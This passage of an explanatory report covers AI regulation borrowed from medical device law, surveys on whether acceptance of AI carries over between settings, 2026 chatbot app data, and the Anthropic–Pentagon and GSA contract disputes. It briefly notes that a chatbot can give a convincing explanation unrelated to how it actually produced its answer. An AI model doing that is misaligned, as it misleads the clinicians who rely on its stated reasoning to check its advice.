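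The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also notify the European Commission of these models, but they do not need its approval to release them. The Commission can order a model withdrawn, as medical regulators can with devices.

European reporting deadlines provide the best evidence of a direct loan from medicine:

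| Document | Usual deadline | After a death | Shortest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation (2017) | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days, for a serious threat to public health |
| AI Act (2024), high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days, for example for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | 15 days | 10 days | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

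The AI Act and the medical rules share three reporting deadlines for similar degrees of harm, which is much less likely to be a coincidence than one shared deadline would be. California also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so that deadline alone would be weak evidence of a medical origin. The Act's high-risk systems include programs that sort job applications, so a medical timetable now covers software with no connection to health.

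Other features the AI Act shares with medical regulation, such as technical files and safety marks, are part of general European product safety rules that also cover lifts and toys. The reporting deadlines are a better sign of medicine's influence because they are so specific. They apply after a product is on the market, so the rules for general-purpose AI adopt medicine's system for reporting harm but not its requirement for approval before sale.

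### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA is reconsidering its methods because of generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments. The paper is not a draft rule, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. In the press release (FDA, 2026), the head of its device centre called the eventual approach "a potential model for regulators around the world".

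The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how much the software does on its own and how serious a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity, which an invented program for blood pressure can illustrate:

| Level of activity | What the program might do |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | Explain what a reading means |
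| Directs an action | Tell the patient to take a second tablet |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Change the prescription while a nurse oversees it |
| Acts on its own | Change the prescription and order the tablets |

How much control a program has is also a factor in the military standard MIL-STD-882E, but the resemblance does not show that the FDA copied the standard. Lenz compares the FDA's scheme with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and Covington compares it with an FDA draft on AI in drug applications. Covington also notes that the agency has not explained how the ratings relate to the three existing device classes or how much evidence each rating would require.

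For testing, the FDA looked to how doctors qualify. Trainees pass examinations, work under supervision and undergo later checks. Software would similarly start with benchmarks, which are reusable tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps by running the software in a clinic without letting anyone act on its output, or by having it talk to people playing patients. Lenz also lists other options, including a prospective study.

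AI companies usually compare general-purpose models using benchmarks, so this part of the plan brings an AI industry practice into medical review. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA considers the range of possible inputs and outputs too large to test in full, which gives it a practical reason to use benchmarks. But an examination works for doctors partly because a person who can answer hard questions usually also has the ordinary skills that go with them. A model may pass the same examination and still make mistakes that no doctor would. Khlaaf and West's objection to general tests applies less strongly here, since the FDA would also evaluate the finished device for its intended use.

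The FDA has also proposed a way to handle devices that run on another company's model. The developer of that model could give the agency confidential information in a "master file". Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a company that makes gel capsules and tells the FDA, but not the drug company, how it makes them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. This answers Carpenter and Ezell's question about who holds the licence, but it makes the device maker's job difficult, because an AI company can update a model that thousands of products use, whereas a gel capsule stays the same after approval. The FDA has therefore asked how device makers could detect such updates and respond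 to them.

Its most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz recalls that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to follow through. She suggests that if it does so for generative AI, it might do the same for other types of device. AI would then have led the FDA, which others had hoped to use as a model for regulating AI, to loosen its own standards.

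The proposal drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Several came from groups whose members would have to follow the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part rating in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the agency not to apply it to software that does not legally count as a device. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby, wanted manufacturers to be accountable for their products. It also asked for advance plans for changes and for "sandboxes" in which federal and state authorities would let companies try out products under supervision, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

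Formal rules may be years away, since the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance came years later. Lenz also thinks the agency has skipped a basic step by not discussing how makers should specify what a generative device is supposed to do. Without that specification, nobody can decide which test results are good enough.

### Treating patients before authorisation

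Some generative AI devices can already reach patients without the FDA authorisation usually required before sale. Under TEMPO, a pilot it announced in December 2025, the FDA does not intend to enforce that requirement for selected devices. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a programme in which Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, pays for technology that helps people manage chronic conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* reports that makers can also ask the FDA not to enforce certain research rules, including those on informed consent and ethics boards.

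In return, companies must collect and report data on how patients fare. The agency expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care, and it considers the risks and whether a device can reasonably be expected to help. However, FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for their uses in the pilot.

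The first company selected for the FDA's digital device pilot was Dexcom, which also made the first continuous glucose monitor sold without a prescription. Dexcom's new program combines glucose readings with AI advice and helps screen people for diabetes. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* listed three more participants by 21 August 2026. Two of the four products use generative AI: a tool from Cadence that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medicine, and Limbic's Unpacked, a voice program that gives talking therapy to people with depression or anxiety.

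Unpacked holds 20-minute sessions by telephone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, so the program had already undergone some testing, but it still lacks the kind of proof that Flow had to provide for its headset.

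Data from ordinary care may not supply that proof. People often seek treatment for depression when they feel worst, and many would improve without it. In Flow's trial, people who received sham stimulation also improved. If Unpacked's patients improve by a similar amount, the FDA will need a comparison group to know whether the program helped. The data could still show common problems, such as patients giving up or alerts arriving too late.

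The FDA says it designed the TEMPO pilot partly to suit the "rapid and iterative nature" of digital health products. Software companies normally release a product, watch how people use it and improve it. TEMPO brings this practice into medicine on a small scale, but the FDA selects the participants, and they have a duty to report that most software companies do not have.

### Health chatbots outside review

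Many health tools never need the FDA's permission. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. Software that advises clinicians is excluded if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is excluded if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

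On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the rules for both groups. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered it unusual for the agency to make such significant changes without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation, although neither document setting them out specifically mentions AI. The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

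Under these rules, the same language model could be in three different legal positions:

1. A hospital's chatbot suggests a medicine to a doctor and shows the sources for its suggestion. It can stay outside review if the doctor can check the reasoning. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* warns that the FDA is more likely to call a program a device if clinicians cannot see how it works.
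2. A consumer app gives advice about sleep and stress, and its maker says that it does not diagnose or treat anything. It can stay outside review as a wellness product.
3. Another app claims to treat depression. It is a medical device, and its maker needs authorisation or a place in a scheme such as TEMPO.

The condition that a doctor be able to review the reasons for the hospital chatbot's answers is hard to apply to a language model. A doctor can look up a dose in a cited source but cannot trace how the patient's history affected the model's answer. A chatbot can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer, so a doctor who has read the explanation may not have reviewed the real reasons.

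People do not always use a consumer app for the purpose its maker describes. Someone with severe depression can ask a general chatbot for help and receive much the same conversation that a therapy app would offer. Clinicians monitor Limbic's program and its results must be reported, while the general chatbot may have neither safeguard and far more users. The current rules therefore put the greatest burden on companies that openly offer treatment.

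States have begun to regulate some of these uses without relying on device law. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for tasks such as paperwork. California requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The Illinois law extends the much older medical rule that only licensed people may treat patients, and it can apply to a chatbot that the FDA would never review.

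## Surveys and experiments on whether acceptance carries over

Researchers can learn whether people who accept a technology in a hospital or an army go on to accept it at home only by asking them or watching what they do. They had already done this for biotechnology, nuclear power and drones before most people had used a chatbot.

### Engineered insulin and engineered food

Insulin from genetically engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982. The first engineered whole food, a slow-ripening tomato, reached American shops in 1994, and engineered soya began arriving in Europe in 1996. If acceptance carried over from medicine to food, more than a decade of uneventful use of the insulin should have made Europeans fairly relaxed about engineered food.

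In 1996 the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked just over 16,000 people in the 15 member states about six uses of biotechnology, including medicines and food. For each use, people said whether it was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. The question about medicines used insulin as its example. The social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues analysed the answers and found strong support for engineered medicines and genetic testing, but much weaker support for engineered food.

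Comparing the four answers, Gaskell's group also found that people rarely supported a use they thought useless. They would accept some risk if they thought the use worthwhile and had no moral objection, but a moral objection acted as a veto, whatever they thought of the benefits. This explains why a medical purpose did not guarantee support. Many Europeans also opposed engineering animals to supply organs for transplants, though they could see the medical benefit.

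The gap between medicine and food persisted in the 2010 survey of more than 26,000 people in the EU. Sixty-four per cent approved of gene therapy, while only 23 per cent agreed that engineered food should be encouraged and 61 per cent disagreed. The wording of the questions probably widened the gap, because people could approve of gene therapy on condition that strict laws governed it, but it is far too wide for wording alone to explain. The figures are also evidence against opposition spreading from food to medicine, because years of public argument about food had not turned most Europeans against genetic medicine.

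The acceptance of insulin might have failed to spread for other reasons. Many people probably never knew that bacteria made it. The soya also arrived a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, when the public had good reason to distrust official assurances about food. And in later work Gaskell and colleagues argued that many Europeans rejected engineered food mainly because they saw no benefit in it. Engineered insulin clearly benefits diabetics, whereas the early crops mostly helped farmers.

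The surveys show that a technology's successful first use in medicine is not enough to win it acceptance elsewhere. Europeans might have opposed genetically engineered food even more strongly if engineered insulin had never existed, but the surveys can't test that.

### Nuclear power and the bomb

Nuclear power is the best-known possible example of military stigma, in which a technology's first use gives its later uses a bad reputation. The world learned about nuclear energy from the bombing of Hiroshima, nine years before any reactor supplied a power grid.

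In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked small groups of people in Eugene, Oregon, to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, and gave the same task to 15 professional risk assessors.

| | League of Women Voters members | Students | Business club members | Risk assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1st | 1st | 8th | 20th |
| X-rays | 22nd | 17th | 24th | 7th |

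The lay groups feared a nuclear power disaster rather than radiation as such, since both technologies expose people to radiation. They thought nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but many expected a disaster to kill tens of thousands. Slovic and his colleagues thought these expectations resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war more than any likely reactor accident.

Slovic later used word association to study such images. In surveys he published with James Flynn and Mark Layman in 1991, more than 3,000 Americans said what came to mind when they heard the phrase "underground nuclear waste repository". More than half of the associations were negative, typically danger, death or pollution. Far fewer people mentioned war or weapons. The surveys are therefore good evidence of dread but rather weak evidence that the bomb caused it. Somebody who dislikes nuclear waste for other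 reasons may also mention the bomb because it is the most vivid image available.

Reactor accidents are a rival explanation, and they account better for the timing of public opposition. In the mid-1970s, three decades after Hiroshima, most Americans polled still favoured building more nuclear plants. Support fell after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and was lower still after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed about 34,000 people in 47 countries and reported that support had dropped from 57 to 49 per cent, though it got the earlier figure by asking people to recall their previous views.

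Japan is a difficult case for the stigma explanation, because it is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, yet it had 54 reactors by the time of Fukushima. But accidents cannot explain everything, because the Eugene rankings and Austria's referendum of November 1978 both came before Three Mile Island. In the referendum, Austrians voted by a margin of about one per cent not to let a finished nuclear power station open.

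The two explanations are compatible. People may have learned from the bomb to imagine a reactor accident as a catastrophe, and real accidents may then have turned that fear into opposition. But people in every country knew about the bomb before their country had reactors, so there is no population without that knowledge for comparison.

### The word "drone"

Drones allow an experiment that nuclear power does not. By 2014 Americans knew drones well as weapons, while most civilian uses were still new. Some in the industry feared that the word "drone" made people think of military strikes, and they tried to persuade journalists to stop using it.

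PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, tested whether the word mattered. They recruited 877 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 576 in late 2014 and 301 a year later. Each person read a short description of an organisation that was exploring uses for the technology. The researchers varied five details at random:

- the name: "drone", "aerial robot", "unmanned aerial vehicle" or "unmanned aerial system"
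- the purpose: sampling water to protect the environment, delivering packages to help the economy, or detecting crime
- the user: the US government or a private company
- how far the machine flew itself
- whether the description stressed gaining a benefit or preventing a harm

Participants then rated their support from 1 to 7. Calling the aircraft an "aerial robot" instead of a "drone" made no detectable difference. Support was 0.09 points higher for "aerial robot", with a margin of error from about 0.2 lower to 0.4 higher, so any effect of the word is probably small. Purpose mattered far more. Compared with sampling water, support was 1.36 points lower for detecting crime and 0.58 points lower for deliveries.

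| Purpose | Supported it in 2014 | Opposed it in 2014 | Supported it in 2015 | Opposed it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 68% | 17% | 71% | 16% |
| Economy | 60% | 28% | 54% | 33% |
| Security | 39% | 48% | 39% | 51% |

People also preferred government users to companies, by about a quarter of a point, and gave more support to users they considered trustworthy. Whether a human or a computer flew the drone made no clear difference.

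The industry's efforts to change the vocabulary were apparently wasted. The experiment provides less evidence about military stigma, because none of the purposes was warfare and changing the name may not have removed the military association. Only 33 per cent of participants had heard of aerial robots, compared with 92 per cent for drones, but all of them read a definition first and could have pictured a missile strike under any of the four names. Researchers could test for stigma directly by reminding half the participants about military strikes before asking everyone about package delivery.

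Earlier polls cited by PytlikZillig and colleagues also don't fit easily with a simple stigma. Americans were fairly positive about military drones but less keen on package-delivery drones, so approval of the military use had not carried over to delivery.

### Autonomous surgery, weapons and cars

Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, asked each respondent about several uses of AI. They added questions to a large American election survey in 2018 and 2020, each time with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. Respondents rated their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), with a midpoint of 2.5.

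| Autonomous technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

The small rise for vehicles could be due to chance. By 2020 all four averages were below the midpoint. Weapons scored lowest in both years, but cyber defence, the other military use, scored about as well as surgery and vehicles. People were evidently reacting to what the AI would do, and a military setting alone did not lead them to rate it poorly. The 2020 score for weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question specified a mission of high importance to national security.

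The researchers expected people familiar with AI to support it more. They gave each person in the 2020 survey a score from 0 to 5, based on whether the person used AI at home or work, recognised that services such as Netflix use algorithms, and could answer two factual questions. Compared with a low score, a high score was associated with 10 per cent more support for autonomous surgery, 9 per cent more for vehicles and 6 per cent more for cyber defence. The score had no clear relationship with support for weapons.

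Nearly two thirds of the sample scored 0 or 1, and only three people scored 5, so the top of the scale rests on very few answers. The result for weapons also changes when the score is split into its parts. People who said they used AI at home or work were more supportive of autonomous weapons too, while doing well on the factual questions made no significant difference to support for anything. Acceptance seems to have been linked more to using AI than to knowing about it.

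Experience of handing over a task also mattered. More than 60 per cent of people who had used a ride-sharing app supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 42 per cent of those who had not. The difference persisted after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for age, education and similar factors. They had expected autonomous surgery to get more support than autonomous cars because patients always leave an operation to somebody else, but it did not. They suggest this is because passengers choose to hand over the wheel and can take it back, a choice patients don't have.

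Horowitz and colleagues found that people familiar with AI from ordinary life, including film recommendations, were more accepting of AI in operating theatres. If attitudes do spread between settings, daily use may be shaping views of high-stakes use, which is the reverse of the beachhead claim. That direction would fit general-purpose AI, which reached the public first. However, the surveys predate ChatGPT and had different respondents each year, so they cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed.

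### Trust in AI by setting since 2025

Newer surveys also find that acceptance depends on the task. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults where AI should play a role. About three quarters were willing to let it help forecast the weather and two thirds to let it help develop medicines, but 73 per cent wanted it to have no role in advising people about their religious faith. People were not simply ranking the tasks by physical danger, since AI does not injure anyone by discussing religion.

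Public opinion on military AI also varies a great deal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. In it, 61 per cent of people supported the weapons when told that they protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, but 41 per cent did when told that they were offensive weapons with no such advantage. Most studies from the mid-2010s found majorities against military AI, but the review also cites Japanese research from 2024 that found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology.

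*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) addresses carry-over most directly. For this paper, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. One explanation it considers is that people judge military AI as an extension of AI in general, so someone who likes chatbots will tend to accept AI in an army's logistics office. Another is that people are judging military power, in which case a pacifist and a hawk could both happily use the same chatbot but disagree completely about the army's version. The paper also asks whether fear of autonomous weapons affects views of every other military use of AI.

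These explanations have different consequences for civilian AI. A military scandal could damage trust in a homework helper if people hold one general attitude to AI, but it should not if they are judging military power. A survey taken at a single time can show how closely attitudes to military and civilian AI are correlated, but not whether a change in one would change the other.

People may also act differently from what they tell pollsters. In a review of the psychology of trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting behaviour and hold that trust is specific to particular AI systems and depends on context. Americans have become warier of AI while using more of it. According to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief from a company that estimates app use, Pew found that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37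 per cent in 2021. Even so, more people were using chatbot apps each day than a year before.

### After OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

A military contract in early 2026 tested whether chatbot users would act on their opinions. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lost its Pentagon contract in a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Users who objected could delete ChatGPT in seconds and install a rival for free, so acting on their opinion was unusually easy.

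*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295 per cent more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, up from 124th a month earlier.

A large percentage rise in deletions can still involve few people. If one user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, a rise of 295 per cent would bring that to about four in 1,000. Lee estimated that the number of Americans using the ChatGPT app each day was only about 2 per cent lower than the week before. Visits to the website were down by 17 per cent, but that is a comparison of a Sunday with a Monday, when more people are at work. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people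 had taken action, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. The campaign's count included people who had only shared a message. Even if everyone counted had cancelled, they would have been about one in 600 of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

In the download rankings the reaction was brief. ChatGPT was back in first place in March, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD* called the backlash "short-lived". Rankings respond to new downloads, though, and say nothing about who keeps using an app. Apptopia's estimates of daily use run for longer:

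| Month | ChatGPT's share of Americans' daily chatbot app use | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | about 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| July 2026 | – | 16.6% |
| August 2026 | – | 14.4% |

The later briefs also count Meta's chatbot, so the summer figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Claude's share more than doubled in March and stayed high for months. ChatGPT's decline is much harder to attribute to the Pentagon agreement. The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share had already fallen from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February 2026. It lost about three points in March, roughly what it had lost in February before the agreement, and Apptopia recorded a fall of less than one point in April. A lasting boycott should have sped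 up the decline.

Most people who took up Claude do not seem to have left ChatGPT. In January, 58.3 per cent of Claude's app users also used ChatGPT. By May that had risen to 65.8 per cent, and Apptopia concluded from this that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. Some objectors may have kept both apps, or deleted ChatGPT and come back. The number of Americans using ChatGPT's app each day fell by 12 per cent between January and May, but TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) shows that the app's worldwide audience was still growing.

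ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for longer than the rankings suggest. Futurism reported Sensor Tower figures showing that they were up 413 per cent year on year in March and 132 per cent in April. Part of that rise is due to ChatGPT having more users than a year earlier.

Surveys of the general population show a smaller change than the app data. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with Ipsos to ask Americans which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who had used Claude was 3.0 per cent in the first days of March, 4.4 per cent in the middle of the month and 4.3 per cent in early April. The upward trend was barely statistically significant. In the first of these surveys, Ipsos (2026) found that 31 per cent had used ChatGPT, about ten times Claude's share. In another series, from Edison Research, Claude use rose from 4 per cent in February to 9 per cent in May, according to PPC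 Land. Epoch AI cautions that it cannot tie the increase in its own survey to any one event, because it did not ask people for their reasons.

Claude was also gaining users before the dispute. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement in February mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the top ten of Apple's App Store on 13 February. The agreement is still the most plausible cause of the jump at the end of the month, because the deletions and hostile reviews began the day the news spread. It is a less plausible cause of Claude's growth in May or June.

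It is also unclear what the protesters objected to. Claude had already been helping the US military to process targets. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were angry at what they saw as opportunism, because OpenAI's chief executive had backed Anthropic's position shortly before signing the contract that Anthropic refused. Google's Gemini was the first chatbot on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website in December 2025, and Apptopia found that its share of American users stayed at about 25 per cent from then until March. Military use on its own apparently did not drive many people away, but a public quarrel in which one company seemed to have principles and another seemed to profit from dropping them had a visible effect.

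The episode therefore supports a weak form of carry-over, in which news about a military use can change what some civilians do with the same product, at least for a few days and when a free substitute is available. It is not evidence that a defence contract makes civilians trust a chatbot more.

### Why correlated attitudes are weak evidence

Surveys often find that people who accept AI in one setting also accept it in another. A general liking for technology could produce both attitudes, so the first may not have caused the second.

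Suppose a town has 100 enthusiasts and 100 sceptics. Each enthusiast has an 80 per cent chance of accepting AI in surgery and, independently, an 80 per cent chance of accepting it at home. For sceptics, both chances are 20 per cent. On average, 80 enthusiasts and 20 sceptics will accept AI in surgery, and 68 of these 100 people will also accept it at home. Of the 100 who reject it in surgery, only 32 will accept it at home. A pollster would find a 36-point gap even though nobody's opinion about one use affected their opinion about the other, so persuading every sceptic to accept AI in surgery would not change acceptance at home.

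Accepting AI at home could also make people more willing to accept it in hospital, as the results on familiarity hint. Adjusting for age, income and education helps only if those measures capture what makes someone an enthusiast, which they do poorly.

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can at least show which change came first. Researchers could interview several thousand people who do not use AI at home, then interview them again every six months for three years. They would test whether people who came to accept medical AI in one period were more likely to start using a home product in the next than others who began with the same view of home products. They would also test whether people who started using a home product were more likely to come to accept medical AI in the next period. The results could still mislead if an outside event, such as a popular television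 series about robot doctors, changed the two attitudes at different speeds.

Random assignment would deal with that problem. A health service planning to introduce an AI tool in 60 hospitals could draw lots to decide which 30 went first. Staff would have to tell patients when the tool was being used, since people can't carry over an experience they never noticed. Six months later, researchers would offer patients from all 60 hospitals a free AI product for the home and record who used it. If a larger share of patients from the first 30 hospitals used it, the medical use would have caused the difference.

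A military version would be cheaper, because most civilians meet military AI only in the news. Researchers could give half the participants a true report that the armed forces use a certain chatbot to select targets, and the other half an equally long report about its use by an insurance company. Everyone would then choose between that chatbot and a rival to use over the next few months. The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 55 to 50 per cent in the share choosing the chatbot. The follow-up matters more than the first choice, because early reactions don't show whether people stay with a new app. In March 2026 the hostile reviews and the move to the top of the download chart came within days, but it took until summer to see how many people had kept the new app.

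## AI contract terms that moved from defence towards civilian government

The dispute that led some people to install Claude in February 2026 was about a few words in a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to keep two prohibitions. They disagreed about a norm that matters to every buyer of general-purpose AI, namely whether the customer or the maker decides what a purchased model may do. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a very similar term for civilian agencies. All three set out their positions in dated documents, so readers can trace how much of the norm moved from defence towards civilian government.

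### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Department of Defense began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what happened next, based on a later court opinion:

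- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
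- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally stop buying. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, notes that the department instead invoked the rarely used Supply Chain Security Act. The exclusion also barred contractors from building Claude into the department's systems.

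Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a military operation fail. Judge Gregory Katsas later accepted this argument and warned in an opinion of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Thayer objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from a think tank founded by former Trump officials.

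Anthropic said it banned the use of its models for autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, and for domestic surveillance because that violates fundamental rights. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second. Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which Anthropic denied.

Restrictions on a model can be contractual or technical, and the argument about shutdowns does not separate the two. A ban in a contract is a promise by the customer, who may face a complaint or lose the account for breaking it. A model refuses a request because its maker trained it to refuse or put a filter in front of it. Deleting the ban would have left the training and filters in place. The department's fear is more plausible if a supplier can close the account or change the model remotely, since a disagreement about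 terms could then interrupt a service that soldiers depend on.

At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed that AI is unpredictable. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the models of companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms are unpredictable too, so unpredictability is a much better reason to test every model than to exclude one.

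No American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, and many of the limits on them are in Pentagon policy, which the secretary can change. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts whatever later officials allow, whereas Anthropic's ban would have survived a change of policy. Supporters of the department can reply that voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of service.

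### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company brought two cases. Anthropic (2026) distinguished the two cases in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the label for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
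| Main ruling | 27 August: struck down the label | 25 September: upheld the label by 2 to 1 |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label and Trump's ban on Anthropic across the federal government. The ruling also blocked an order in which Hegseth forbade companies that work for the military to deal with Anthropic at all. In Washington, Katsas wrote that the secretary had stayed within his authority, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

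The D.C. Circuit decided that a particular law allowed the department to exclude a supplier. The ruling does not establish that customers should control every lawful use of a model, nor does it oblige civilian agencies to copy the Pentagon's term.

The ruling could still spread the norm by making companies afraid to refuse. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might drop its restrictions to avoid the same treatment, and if it used one set of terms for all its customers, its civilian customers would get the military terms. This is plausible, but a company that drops its restrictions quietly leaves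 little evidence.

Anthropic's case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a prediction on.

### GSA's three versions

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies can order products on terms GSA has already negotiated. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that these contracts have typically incorporated the vendor's own licence agreement. For about a decade GSA had tried to match commercial software terms, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*.

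GSA broke with this practice on 6 March 2026, the day the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude. GSA's draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required vendors to give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

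After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It issued the final clause around the end of September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), written for the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the two drafts. The main accounts of the final text are *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

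| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Schedule contracts for AI, including AI that contractors use in their own work | All GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, except through common products such as word processors | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Permitted uses | "any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of work in the contract | No reported change from June |
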